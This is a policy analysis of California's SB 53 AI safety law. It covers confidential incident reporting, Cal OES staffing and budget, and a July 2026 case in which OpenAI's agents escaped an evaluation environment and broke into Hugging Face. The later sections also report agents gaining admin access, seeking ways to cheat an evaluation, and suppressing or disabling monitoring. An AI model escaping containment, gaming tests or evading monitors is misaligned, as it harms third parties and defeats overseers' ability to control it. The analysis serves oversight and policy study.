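SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports with legislators and the governor but does not require them to. A legislator who suspects that Cal OES is neglecting the reports therefore cannot use the law to demand them. CalMatters reported shortly before SB 53 took effect that the state would share the reports with both legislators and Governor Newsom, possibly with trade secrets removed.

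Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The attorney general must produce a separate annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures, also anonymized.

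Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. If only one developer reported an incident in a year, even a brief description might identify the company. Cal OES could avoid that by publishing little more than the number of incidents reported. But legislators could not tell from that number whether an incident nearly caused serious harm or was a minor technical failure, or whether the company had dealt with it.

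A low number would also be ambiguous. It could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or that they failed to notice incidents. The number of public reports Cal OES left unreviewed might help a reader choose between these explanations, but the annual report doesn't have to include it.

#### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

The argument for confidentiality is that companies will disclose more if their reports will not reach the press or help a rival. Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. CalMatters cites research by a Stanford University group that found only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents. Confidentiality may be a reasonable concession in exchange for information that companies would otherwise withhold.

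Publication can also be dangerous, because a report might describe exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards, and other people could copy the method before the developer fixed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended care with details of specific vulnerabilities and advance notice to the people able to fix them. The industry groups quoted this passage to lawmakers. They also worried that Cal OES's collection of summaries about unreleased models would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments.

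Confidential reporting programs in aviation often protect people who report honest mistakes from some penalties, which is the kind of protection that most encourages candor, but SB 53 does not offer it to companies. Cal OES may give a report to the attorney general, and the act does not stop the attorney general from using it in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the report short, even though the public will never read it.

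The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot check either the companies or the state. Researchers cannot compare a company's report with what they know of the incident, and reporters cannot find out whether Cal OES followed it up. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Confidentiality makes media reports less useful for enforcement because journalists cannot see what a company told the state.

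The working group's report also supports this side. The Assembly analysis quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from it that both policymakers and outside experts need access to what AI companies know about their models' risks. SB 53 gives outside experts access to the published frameworks and transparency reports, but not to the incident reports or internal-use summaries.

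Security is a strong reason to withhold technical details and plans about unreleased models. It is a weaker reason to withhold basic facts, such as how many incidents each company reported or whether Cal OES asked any questions. The Frontier Model Division proposed in 2024 would have published incident reports with identifying details removed, so readers could have studied individual cases, which they cannot do with combined totals.

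### Sorting the reports, and what Cal OES has published

Because the law specifies so little about review, much depends on the procedures Cal OES adopts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on carrying out SB 53, identifies the handling of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It calls this handling "triage", a medical term for a first sorting by urgency. It also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

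The Carnegie report is more optimistic than ARI about the law's design. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. Section 22757.13 offers little support for the claim about verification, at least for Cal OES. The agency can compare a company's report with its published framework, its earlier summaries and any reports from the public, and can ask other agencies for help, but none of this amounts to checking the company's account against its own records.

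One of the report's contributors, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, and the advisory group included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of the agency. Two other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which SB 53 regulates. These connections are relevant to what the report says about how much the state should trust developers, though they do not discredit it.

To sort reports well, Cal OES staff would have to settle some questions that the statute leaves open. They would need to decide which reports to read the same day and how to recognize a report from the public that deserves attention. They would also need a rule for telling the attorney general about possible violations, such as a report that arrived late or contradicted the developer's framework. The rule should also cover missing internal-use summaries, because developers send these only to Cal OES and the attorney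 general might not otherwise learn that one was overdue.

Cal OES had published little about this by May 2026, five months after the law took effect. Its web page had a link to the portal, a short background passage and the text of the rule on internal-use summaries. The page had no advice on how to judge whether a model's deception had materially raised catastrophic risk or on what a useful summary should contain, and no count of the reports received.

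By January 1, 2027, Cal-CSIC must also finish the California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It must include mandatory procedures under which companies that sell AI services to the state share information about threats and vulnerabilities they know of in those services. Other organizations may be able to take part voluntarily. California could then receive warnings about weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone, which SB 53 mostly does not require. But the mandatory procedures cover only services the state buys, so they would not apply to a model that a developer uses solely inside the company.

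The first annual incident report is due the same day. The state's online list of reports that agencies owe the legislature includes it as *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, due every January through at least 2038. In August 2026, the list showed no report filed under that entry.

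## The staff and money behind California's law

California's 2026-27 budget pays for 11 positions to carry out SB 53. They cost about $3.2 million in the first year, plus one manager's salary. Two are at Cal OES, which receives the reports. Eight are at the Department of Justice, which enforces the law, and one is at the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions.

Governor Newsom proposed these amounts in January 2026, and he and legislative leaders announced a final budget agreement on June 26. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists all three SB 53 requests as approved at the proposed amounts. Lawmakers wrote the agreement into the 2026 Budget Act through a bill summarized in the Assembly Budget Committee's *SB 111* (2026). They passed further changes on September 1 in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026).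 The figures below are from the June agreement.

| Agency and law | Positions | 2026-27 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice, SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Technology, SB 53 | 1 | $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, plus the cost of the manager | The manager only |
| Cal OES, AB 979 | 2 requested | $717,000 | $463,000 in 2027-28 |
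| Department of Technology, AB 979 | Temporary help | $408,000 | $286,000 in 2027-28 |

AB 979, a 2025 law, requires Cal-CSIC to finish an AI cybersecurity playbook by January 1, 2027. The two agencies have a combined $1.1 million for the playbook in 2026-27, nearly twice what Cal OES has for SB 53, but that funding lasts only two years.

California's fiscal year starts July 1, six months after SB 53 took effect, so Cal OES had to open its portal and handle the first filings without this money. It then had six months to hire people and produce its first annual incident report, which is due the same day as the playbook.

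### How Cal OES's costs missed the fiscal review

California's legislature has appropriations committees that examine a bill's cost before the full house votes. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for an August 20 hearing, covered the July 17 version of the bill, under which incident reports would go to the attorney general. Lawmakers changed the recipient to Cal OES on September 5. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 a week later, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

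The following spring, Senate budget staff wrote in the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) that Cal OES's budget requests for new laws roughly matched the estimates made while the bills were pending, except for SB 53. The administration said late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of that bill's analysis. Legislators had apparently given the agency the job before receiving an official estimate of its cost.

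The Department of Justice made its estimate when it expected to review the incident reports itself. It lost that duty in September but still asked for eight positions. Senate staff called the request roughly consistent with the earlier estimate and did not comment on the change in duties. The department still has to enforce the law and handle whistleblowers' reports, which may well justify the number. But it now has four times as many people for SB 53 as the agency that took over the incident reports.

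The requests got little public discussion. Staff listed those from Cal OES and the Department of Justice among the items that officials would not present at the March 5 hearing. Tina Curry, then Cal OES's acting director, began by saying that the budget included three changes to carry out new laws, according to CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026). She spent most of her overview on wildfire recovery, delayed federal aid and the state's troubled new 911 system.

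Later in the hearing, Senator Kelly Seyarto urged the agency to be frank about what it needed to help communities hit by smaller fires. "I don't want to be thanked for giving you $10 when you need $100," he said. The legislature gave Cal OES everything the governor requested for SB 53, so if two positions are too few, the administration asked for too little.

### Two positions out of 1,914

The governor's January budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES. The two SB 53 positions are about 0.1 percent of that staff, and the $618,000 is about 0.02 percent of the money.

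The second figure understates the size of the AI work because about $2.4 billion of Cal OES's budget is for a program that handles grants and disaster funding, and much of that money goes to other organizations. SB 53's share of the remaining $600 million is also about 0.1 percent. The Department of Justice's eight positions are 0.13 percent of its 6,093, so Cal OES did not give the law an unusually small share of its resources for an agency of its size.

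The $618,000 that Cal OES received for SB 53 is what an agency typically gets in California's budget for a modest new administrative duty. In the same budget, Cal OES received $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing and sheltering pets during evacuations, and $750,000 to track misinformation and disinformation around the November 2026 election and plan for contingencies.

### The Department of Technology's yearly review

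SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds may need updating as the technology changes. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and send the legislature any recommended updates. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027.

The department's budget proposal describes a much larger job than checking three definitions. As summarized in the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), the work includes:

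- assessing the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to California and its residents;
- following federal and international standards as they develop;
- consulting academic researchers, civil society groups, companies and other government bodies;
- writing the annual report.

One person, an Information Technology Manager II (a general civil service grade), is to manage all this and be the department's main contact with Cal OES, the attorney general and the Government Operations Agency.

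The proposal listed the first report's due date as June 2027. When asked about the date, the administration told Senate staff that it was a typographical error and that the department would meet the January deadline. According to the proposal, the department would miss its deadline without the money. The money became available only six months before the report was due.

Six months is a short time to fill a state job and then write a technical report. In the same set of requests, the department planned to advertise jobs for a new team in its procurement office by August 2026, hire between September and January, and reach full capacity in April 2027. A manager hired at that pace might start after the report was due. The one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants could cover the gap, but from the second report onward, the manager will have to work alone unless the department finds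 more money or reassigns staff.

The department may also struggle to get the evidence it needs for the review. To judge whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold, the manager needs to know how dangerous models trained with less computing power have become. SB 53 gives the department no express right to demand training figures or test results from companies. The department can use published research and whatever companies volunteer, and it can ask Cal OES for incident reports, but Cal OES does not have to share them.

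### What two people could read in a year

Cal OES had not published a count of the filings it receives by May 2026, so any estimate of the workload requires assumptions. This one assumes that each year eight large developers send four internal-use summaries each, frontier developers together report 12 critical safety incidents, and members of the public send 500 reports. It also assumes that the two employees each work 1,750 hours a year after holidays and leave, for a total of 3,500 hours.

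The table compares a quick reading with a careful review. In the quick reading, an employee checks that a document is complete, records it and passes on anything obviously alarming. In the careful review, the employee compares each summary with the company's published framework and earlier summaries, then writes follow-up questions. An incident gets five weeks of one person's time.

| Task | Number a year | Hours for a quick reading | Hours for a careful review |
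|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | 32 | 128 (4 each) | 1,280 (40 each) |
| Developers' incident reports | 12 | 120 (10 each) | 2,400 (200 each) |
| Reports from the public | 500 | 125 (15 minutes each) | 250 (30 minutes each) |
| Annual report to the legislature | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Portal, document security and meetings | – | 500 | 500 |
| **Total** | | **1,073** | **4,630** |

On these assumptions, quick reading takes less than a third of the two employees' time. Careful review would need between two and three people.

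The estimate depends heavily on the number of incidents. SB 53 defines them so narrowly that 12 a year may be too high. With three a year, careful review would take 2,830 hours, which two people could handle. If a widely publicized accident prompted 5,000 reports from the public, careful review would take almost four people, though Cal OES does not have to read public reports.

Annual totals also don't show the busy periods. If all eight companies sent their summaries at the end of each quarter, both employees would need four weeks to review one batch carefully. If a serious incident happened during those weeks, they would have to put the summaries aside, and if one employee was on leave, the other would have to handle both jobs alone.

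Still, two people probably have enough time to read everything developers send, and to read it closely in a year with few submissions. They would also need the expertise to understand it well enough to spot a problem.

### Who at Cal OES could judge a technical claim

Neither the Senate's nor the Assembly's budget summary gives job titles or qualifications for the two SB 53 positions. As a rough comparison, the AB 979 work at Cal OES costs $463,000 in its second year for two positions, or about $231,500 each. If the SB 53 employees cost the same, Cal OES would have about $155,000 a year left for the portal and any outside experts, less than half of what the Department of Technology received for temporary help with its first report.

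Cal OES also has to compete for AI specialists with private employers, which often pay far more. At least one person with relevant knowledge, Carnegie report contributor Michael Chen, has joined the agency anyway, though it is unclear whether Chen holds one of the two positions.

The two employees can turn to cybersecurity specialists at Cal-CSIC. California's 2023-24 budget added 14 positions and $23.2 million for the center. Its analysts should be able to question a company closely about stolen model weights, including how the intruder got in, what left the network, and how the company knows the intruder is gone. They could also interpret a report that a model had carried out a cyberattack.

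Evaluating a report of deception requires different knowledge. Suppose a company writes that its model switched off a monitoring tool during a programming task, that engineers have since retrained the model, and that the behavior no longer appears in tests. A careful generalist can check that the report arrived on time and covers what the law requires. A specialist in machine learning would also want to know whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether the retraining had removed the behavior or taught the model to hide it. If the incident involved a pathogen, Cal OES would need a biologist as well.

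The AB 979 hires may help a little, but their main job is the playbook, and their funding ends in 2028. The Department of Technology's temporary employee is to assess how state agencies use AI and look for vulnerabilities. That experience is useful, but the work differs from judging what a developer says about an unreleased model. The department said its information security office did not have enough staff to both help write the playbook and monitor AI risks to the state.

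In August, Newsom added to Cal-CSIC's AI work by announcing an AI Cyber Defense Program there. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), the program will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks on critical infrastructure. It could bring people who understand AI to the center where the SB 53 staff work. But the announcement included no budget or number of positions, and without new hires the program would take up the time of analysts whom the SB 53 staff need to consult.

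Cal OES's record on another technical project is a reason for caution. In late 2024 it paused its replacement of the state's 911 system after reports of outages and of lost or misrouted calls at the first dispatch centers to switch over. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. The final budget set aside $2 million for an independent technical evaluation, more than three times Cal OES's annual budget for SB 53. The 911 project is far larger and more expensive than an AI reporting portal, so the comparison is limited. But legislators found that they needed outside experts to check what the agency told them about it, and SB 53 provides no such check on the agency's annual summary of AI incidents.

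### Whether two people are enough

Two people are enough to do the minimum that SB 53 requires of Cal OES, which is to keep two reporting channels open, read developers' incident reports and write an annual summary. The state assigns even fewer people to simple record-keeping. For example, the Department of Food and Agriculture received one position and $187,000 a year to collect veterinary certificates for dogs, check their accuracy, keep them for five years and make them available to the public.

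One argument against a bigger team is that it would have little to do. Without the power to demand logs or test models, ten machine learning researchers could learn little from a three-sentence incident report. On this view, the legislature should give the agency stronger powers before paying for more experts.

But weak powers also make expertise more important. An inspector who can examine a company's records might find a problem that the company left out of its report. Cal OES staff have only the company's account, so they need to know what a complete one would contain to notice what is missing. They also have to recognize when a routine-looking paragraph describes something the governor should hear about that day, which two generalists could miss even with plenty of time to read.

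Cal OES can ask specialists in other agencies about an incident report, which could make up for some of this. But the law's sharing provision does not cover the internal-use summaries, so Cal OES may have to judge those with its existing staff.

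## The July 2026 OpenAI break-in as a test of California's system

In July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models and were supposed to stay inside a closed research environment. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

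OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). By September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Its models had also gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

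The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

A developer must report an event to Cal OES if it involves a frontier model and fits any of the four descriptions in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An experimental model may not qualify as a frontier model if it is partway through training, because it may not yet have used 10^26 computing operations. But earlier training counts toward the total, so an experimental version of a large existing model would probably qualify.

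The provision on model weights covers unauthorized access, tampering and theft. It has little relevance to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out. It might be more relevant to another event in the complaint, in which OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself, because such access could expose a company's weights. Even so, OpenAI would not have to report that event unless someone was hurt.

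The provision on catastrophic risk is a much better fit for what the agents did. One of the causes it covers is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. But the known effects of the break-in are far below the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the threshold applies to each incident separately, so the state could not add up the damage from all of them.

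Those 80 cases seem to belong under the provision on loss of control, which again requires death or bodily injury. The break-in is not known to have killed or injured anyone. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt, OpenAI would have had to report it. The failure to contain the models would have been the same, so whether a company must report such a failure can depend on which computers its agents reach.

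The deception provision is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it is the best basis for arguing that OpenAI had a duty to report. It applies only if the model deceived its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The agents were in the middle of an evaluation, but the exception does not cover everything that goes wrong during a test. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. If OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, the exception arguably doesn't apply. A lawyer for the company could answer that a model in a hacking test is supposed to get past every control it meets, including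 the tester's. That reading would exempt a large share of the accidents that frontier developers are likely to have, because they routinely test dangerous abilities.

It would be harder to show that the agents deceived anyone. A model can escape through a weakness in its test environment without misleading the people running the test. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the weeks before the attack. If the signs were visible, the agents may not have hidden much from the company. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but he is describing the models in general, not this attack.

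The break-in arguably demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, since hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without their developer noticing. Less than a month later, OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk has materially increased.

A later disclosure fits the deception provision better than the break-in does. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exception for evaluations. It would still have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the episode had materially raised catastrophic risk.

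The state's view of the break-in therefore seems right on three of the four provisions and defensible on the fourth, deception. If OpenAI had been required to report, its 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than August 5, counting from its public announcement. Even if New York's RAISE Act had been in force, it probably would not have required a report to DIGIT, because New York copied California's definition.

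### What Cal OES could have learned from OpenAI

OpenAI was free to send Cal OES a report that the law did not require, and Hugging Face could have filed one too, because the portal is open to the public. Outsiders cannot use a public records request to learn whether or when OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts the reports. Cal OES had no duty to say anything publicly. If the break-in was not a critical safety incident, Cal OES does not have to count it, even anonymously, in the annual report due on January 1.

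According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents ran a months-long breakout before they attacked Hugging Face. The internal-use summaries that large developers must normally send Cal OES every three months would not necessarily have disclosed it. They cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and need not list incidents, and OpenAI could not have described escapes it had not noticed. It is also debatable whether testing an experimental model counts as internal use.

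Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called Governor Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake, Pho reported. The text of SB 1047 mostly supports him. Its definition of an incident covered critical failures of a developer's controls, as well as model behavior that no user had requested. The break-in appears to fit both descriptions. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of "critical harm", but it could not have relied only on the fact that nobody was hurt.

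SB 1047 would also have required OpenAI to write a safety protocol before training the model. A good protocol might have prevented the escape, which a reporting rule could not have done. The report would have gone to the attorney general, whose office later investigated the break-in.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI responded to the gap by asking California to close part of it. On August 21, its global affairs team published a post on LinkedIn calling for changes to SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to Constantin. OpenAI wanted the law to:

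- cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them;
- require developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents;
- require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

The proposal is narrow. Constantin reported that by a serious incident, OpenAI meant one in which a model could get past a third party's security and expose that party's private data. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but an attack that only knocked a website offline would not, because it would expose no private data. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems would not qualify either, since OpenAI is not a third party, although the proposed cybersecurity rules might address that problem.

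OpenAI sent notices if a model had bypassed an organization's security controls or might have made an online service less available, and in some cases where a model had harmed a third party's website. This test was broader than the definition OpenAI proposed for the law, so some events serious enough for OpenAI to warn the victim would not meet that definition.

The request also focused on what a developer should monitor. Even a developer that found an intrusion by monitoring its models carefully could have no duty to tell Cal OES unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

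#### Whose interests the changes would serve

OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies may already have the systems and money to meet such rules, while their competitors may not. On this view, OpenAI would impose on its rivals a cost it already had to pay. OpenAI had said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request could also help it show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously, a month after an embarrassing failure.

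OpenAI's lobbying against SB 53 in 2025 gives some reason for suspicion. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law granted only part of this request, letting Cal OES accept equivalent federal reporting rules.

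Still, a rule can help both OpenAI and the public. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations spends heavily on computing, so the cost of monitoring would exclude fewer rivals than in most industries. Lawmakers could also protect smaller developers by applying the new duties only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, as they did with SB 53's frameworks. The narrow definition of an incident is a better reason for caution than OpenAI's motives are.

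#### What the state did about it

California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after August 31 of an even-numbered year, so OpenAI's request arrived ten days before the deadline. Bills that lawmakers pass in 2027 will normally take effect in January 2028.

Newsom instead acted through his own agencies. The September order revived the "kill switch", and the November recommendations covered reporting, testing and emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to pursue them.

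Of the recommendations, independent testing during development best fits the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. A shutdown power would probably have done little in July. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it days late, so the state would have had nothing to act on until the attack was over.

A shutdown power could have mattered more after the break-in, when officials knew that OpenAI's tests had gone wrong but could do little more than ask the company to stop them. In a letter, 15 state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), demanded that OpenAI halt the tests that led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. They also asked the company to preserve relevant records, which SB 53 does not require developers to do after an incident.

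### The Midas Project's complaint

The most heated public dispute over SB 53 itself was about a developer's duty to follow its published framework, which applies whether or not anyone is harmed. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) described the evidence in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

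In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires of large developers. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

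OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents it published with these models contained no tiers. It published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI therefore published no assessment of the risk that Astra would escape human control, although it had promised to assess this risk for its models and some of them had escaped human control less than two months before Astra's release.

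OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This defense could work if OpenAI had assessed the same risks under a different name. The defense is weakest on loss of control, where the Midas Project found no substitute.

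Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken a promise in its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have left out something that belonged in its transparency reports, which must summarize a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The attorney general could investigate either possibility, but Cal OES has no role in enforcing the frameworks.

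The maximum fine depends on how a court would count violations. It would be $3 million if each release were one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers were one.

Developers choose their own rules under SB 53, as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out to Fortune. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had made a specific promise. A company that had promised only to consider loss of control appropriately would have been much harder to accuse. If the state strictly enforces specific promises but doesn't demand more of vague frameworks, lawyers may advise developers to promise less.

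The complaint also shows an advantage of publication. The Midas Project could compare a framework with three sets of model documents without a subpoena, but nobody outside government can similarly check the reports that developers send to Cal OES. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI had also said at the time that it was confident it had complied.

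### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

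On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of California. The suit relies on two laws, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets officials act against conduct, such as pollution, that endangers the health or safety of many people. Bonta compared AI models to more familiar products, saying, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

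Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it told customers and the public it kept such tests under strict control. In the complaint, he asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from risky practices, and pay civil penalties.

SB 53 is not one of the two laws cited on the front of the complaint, but some of the allegations resemble violations of it. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. A violation of SB 53 could support the lawsuit indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break another law.

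Bonta has practical reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change how it operates. Under SB 53, he would also have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of harm. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can argue that OpenAI misled its customers about security, and he would not have to prove that anyone could have died.

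#### How the state got its information

According to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office, and the office sought more detail through subpoenas. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarized this as an accusation that the company had obstructed the state's investigations.

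OpenAI disputes that picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Some evidence suggests the problem is common. Johnson reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain them through instructions. But if other companies take the same risks, that may be a reason to investigate them too.

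Employees could have helped the state learn more, but SB 53 protects their reports only to certain recipients. It does not list outside evaluators among them, even those the company has brought in to investigate. By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three dispute the company's account, the Associated Press reported. According to Duball, one of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and another outside evaluator during reviews of the break-in.

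### A wider law would need a larger agency

The break-in exposed a gap in SB 53's scope. It provides much less evidence about how well Cal OES does its job, because the law did not require anyone to report the break-in. Hiring better experts at Cal OES would not have changed the law's definition of a reportable incident.

If lawmakers widen the definition, the agency will find it much harder to assess the reports it receives. If OpenAI had been required to report each of its 80 losses of control, and a careful review of each took 200 hours, the reviews would take 16,000 hours. That is a year's work for nine people, and Cal OES has two positions for SB 53. Two people could manage a quick reading of ten hours per report, or 800 hours in total. But many of the reports might describe similar events at the same company, and the staff would need to determine which were minor and which showed that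 its safeguards were failing.

The attorney general's experience suggests that reading would not be enough. The complaint lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office, as many people as the state budgeted for all of the Department of Justice's work on SB 53. They say OpenAI withheld most of what they wanted even though they had subpoenas. Cal OES would be asking OpenAI for the same kind of information, and SB 53 would not require OpenAI to answer.

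## The powers of New York's AI office

New York's AI office, DIGIT, has one important power that Cal OES lacks. It can write regulations that make developers send more information than the RAISE Act requires, including details about the aftermath of an incident. It can also fine a large developer for failing to register, but the act does not let it inspect a company, test a model or order a model off the market. The attorney general handles most violations.

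### From the emergency agency to the financial regulator

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 created no new office. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The division is New York's closest counterpart to Cal OES, so New York started with counterparts to both agencies that California tried in turn, but it ultimately sent the reports elsewhere.

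Governor Hochul wanted the RAISE Act changed and negotiated the chapter amendment that replaced it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) records that Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, introduced the amendment on January 8, 2026. The amendment referred only to "an office" within DFS. Five days later, Hochul announced the name DIGIT in her State of the State address. She proposed a body that would oversee the state's AI regulations generally, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

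The legislature's findings at the start of the amendment explain why the state needs incident reports but not why DFS should receive them. Hochul's broader plan suggests that DFS was chosen because it writes rules for companies, supervises them and penalizes them every day, while an emergency agency mainly prepares for disasters and responds to them. The law firm Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement as another reason. DFS already requires banks and insurers to report many cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents.

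The law does little to protect the office's independence. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. The act does not mention DIGIT by name, set qualifications for its director or give the director a fixed term. A later superintendent could reorganize DIGIT without asking the legislature, as long as some office in DFS carried out the act.

### What the amendment removed and added

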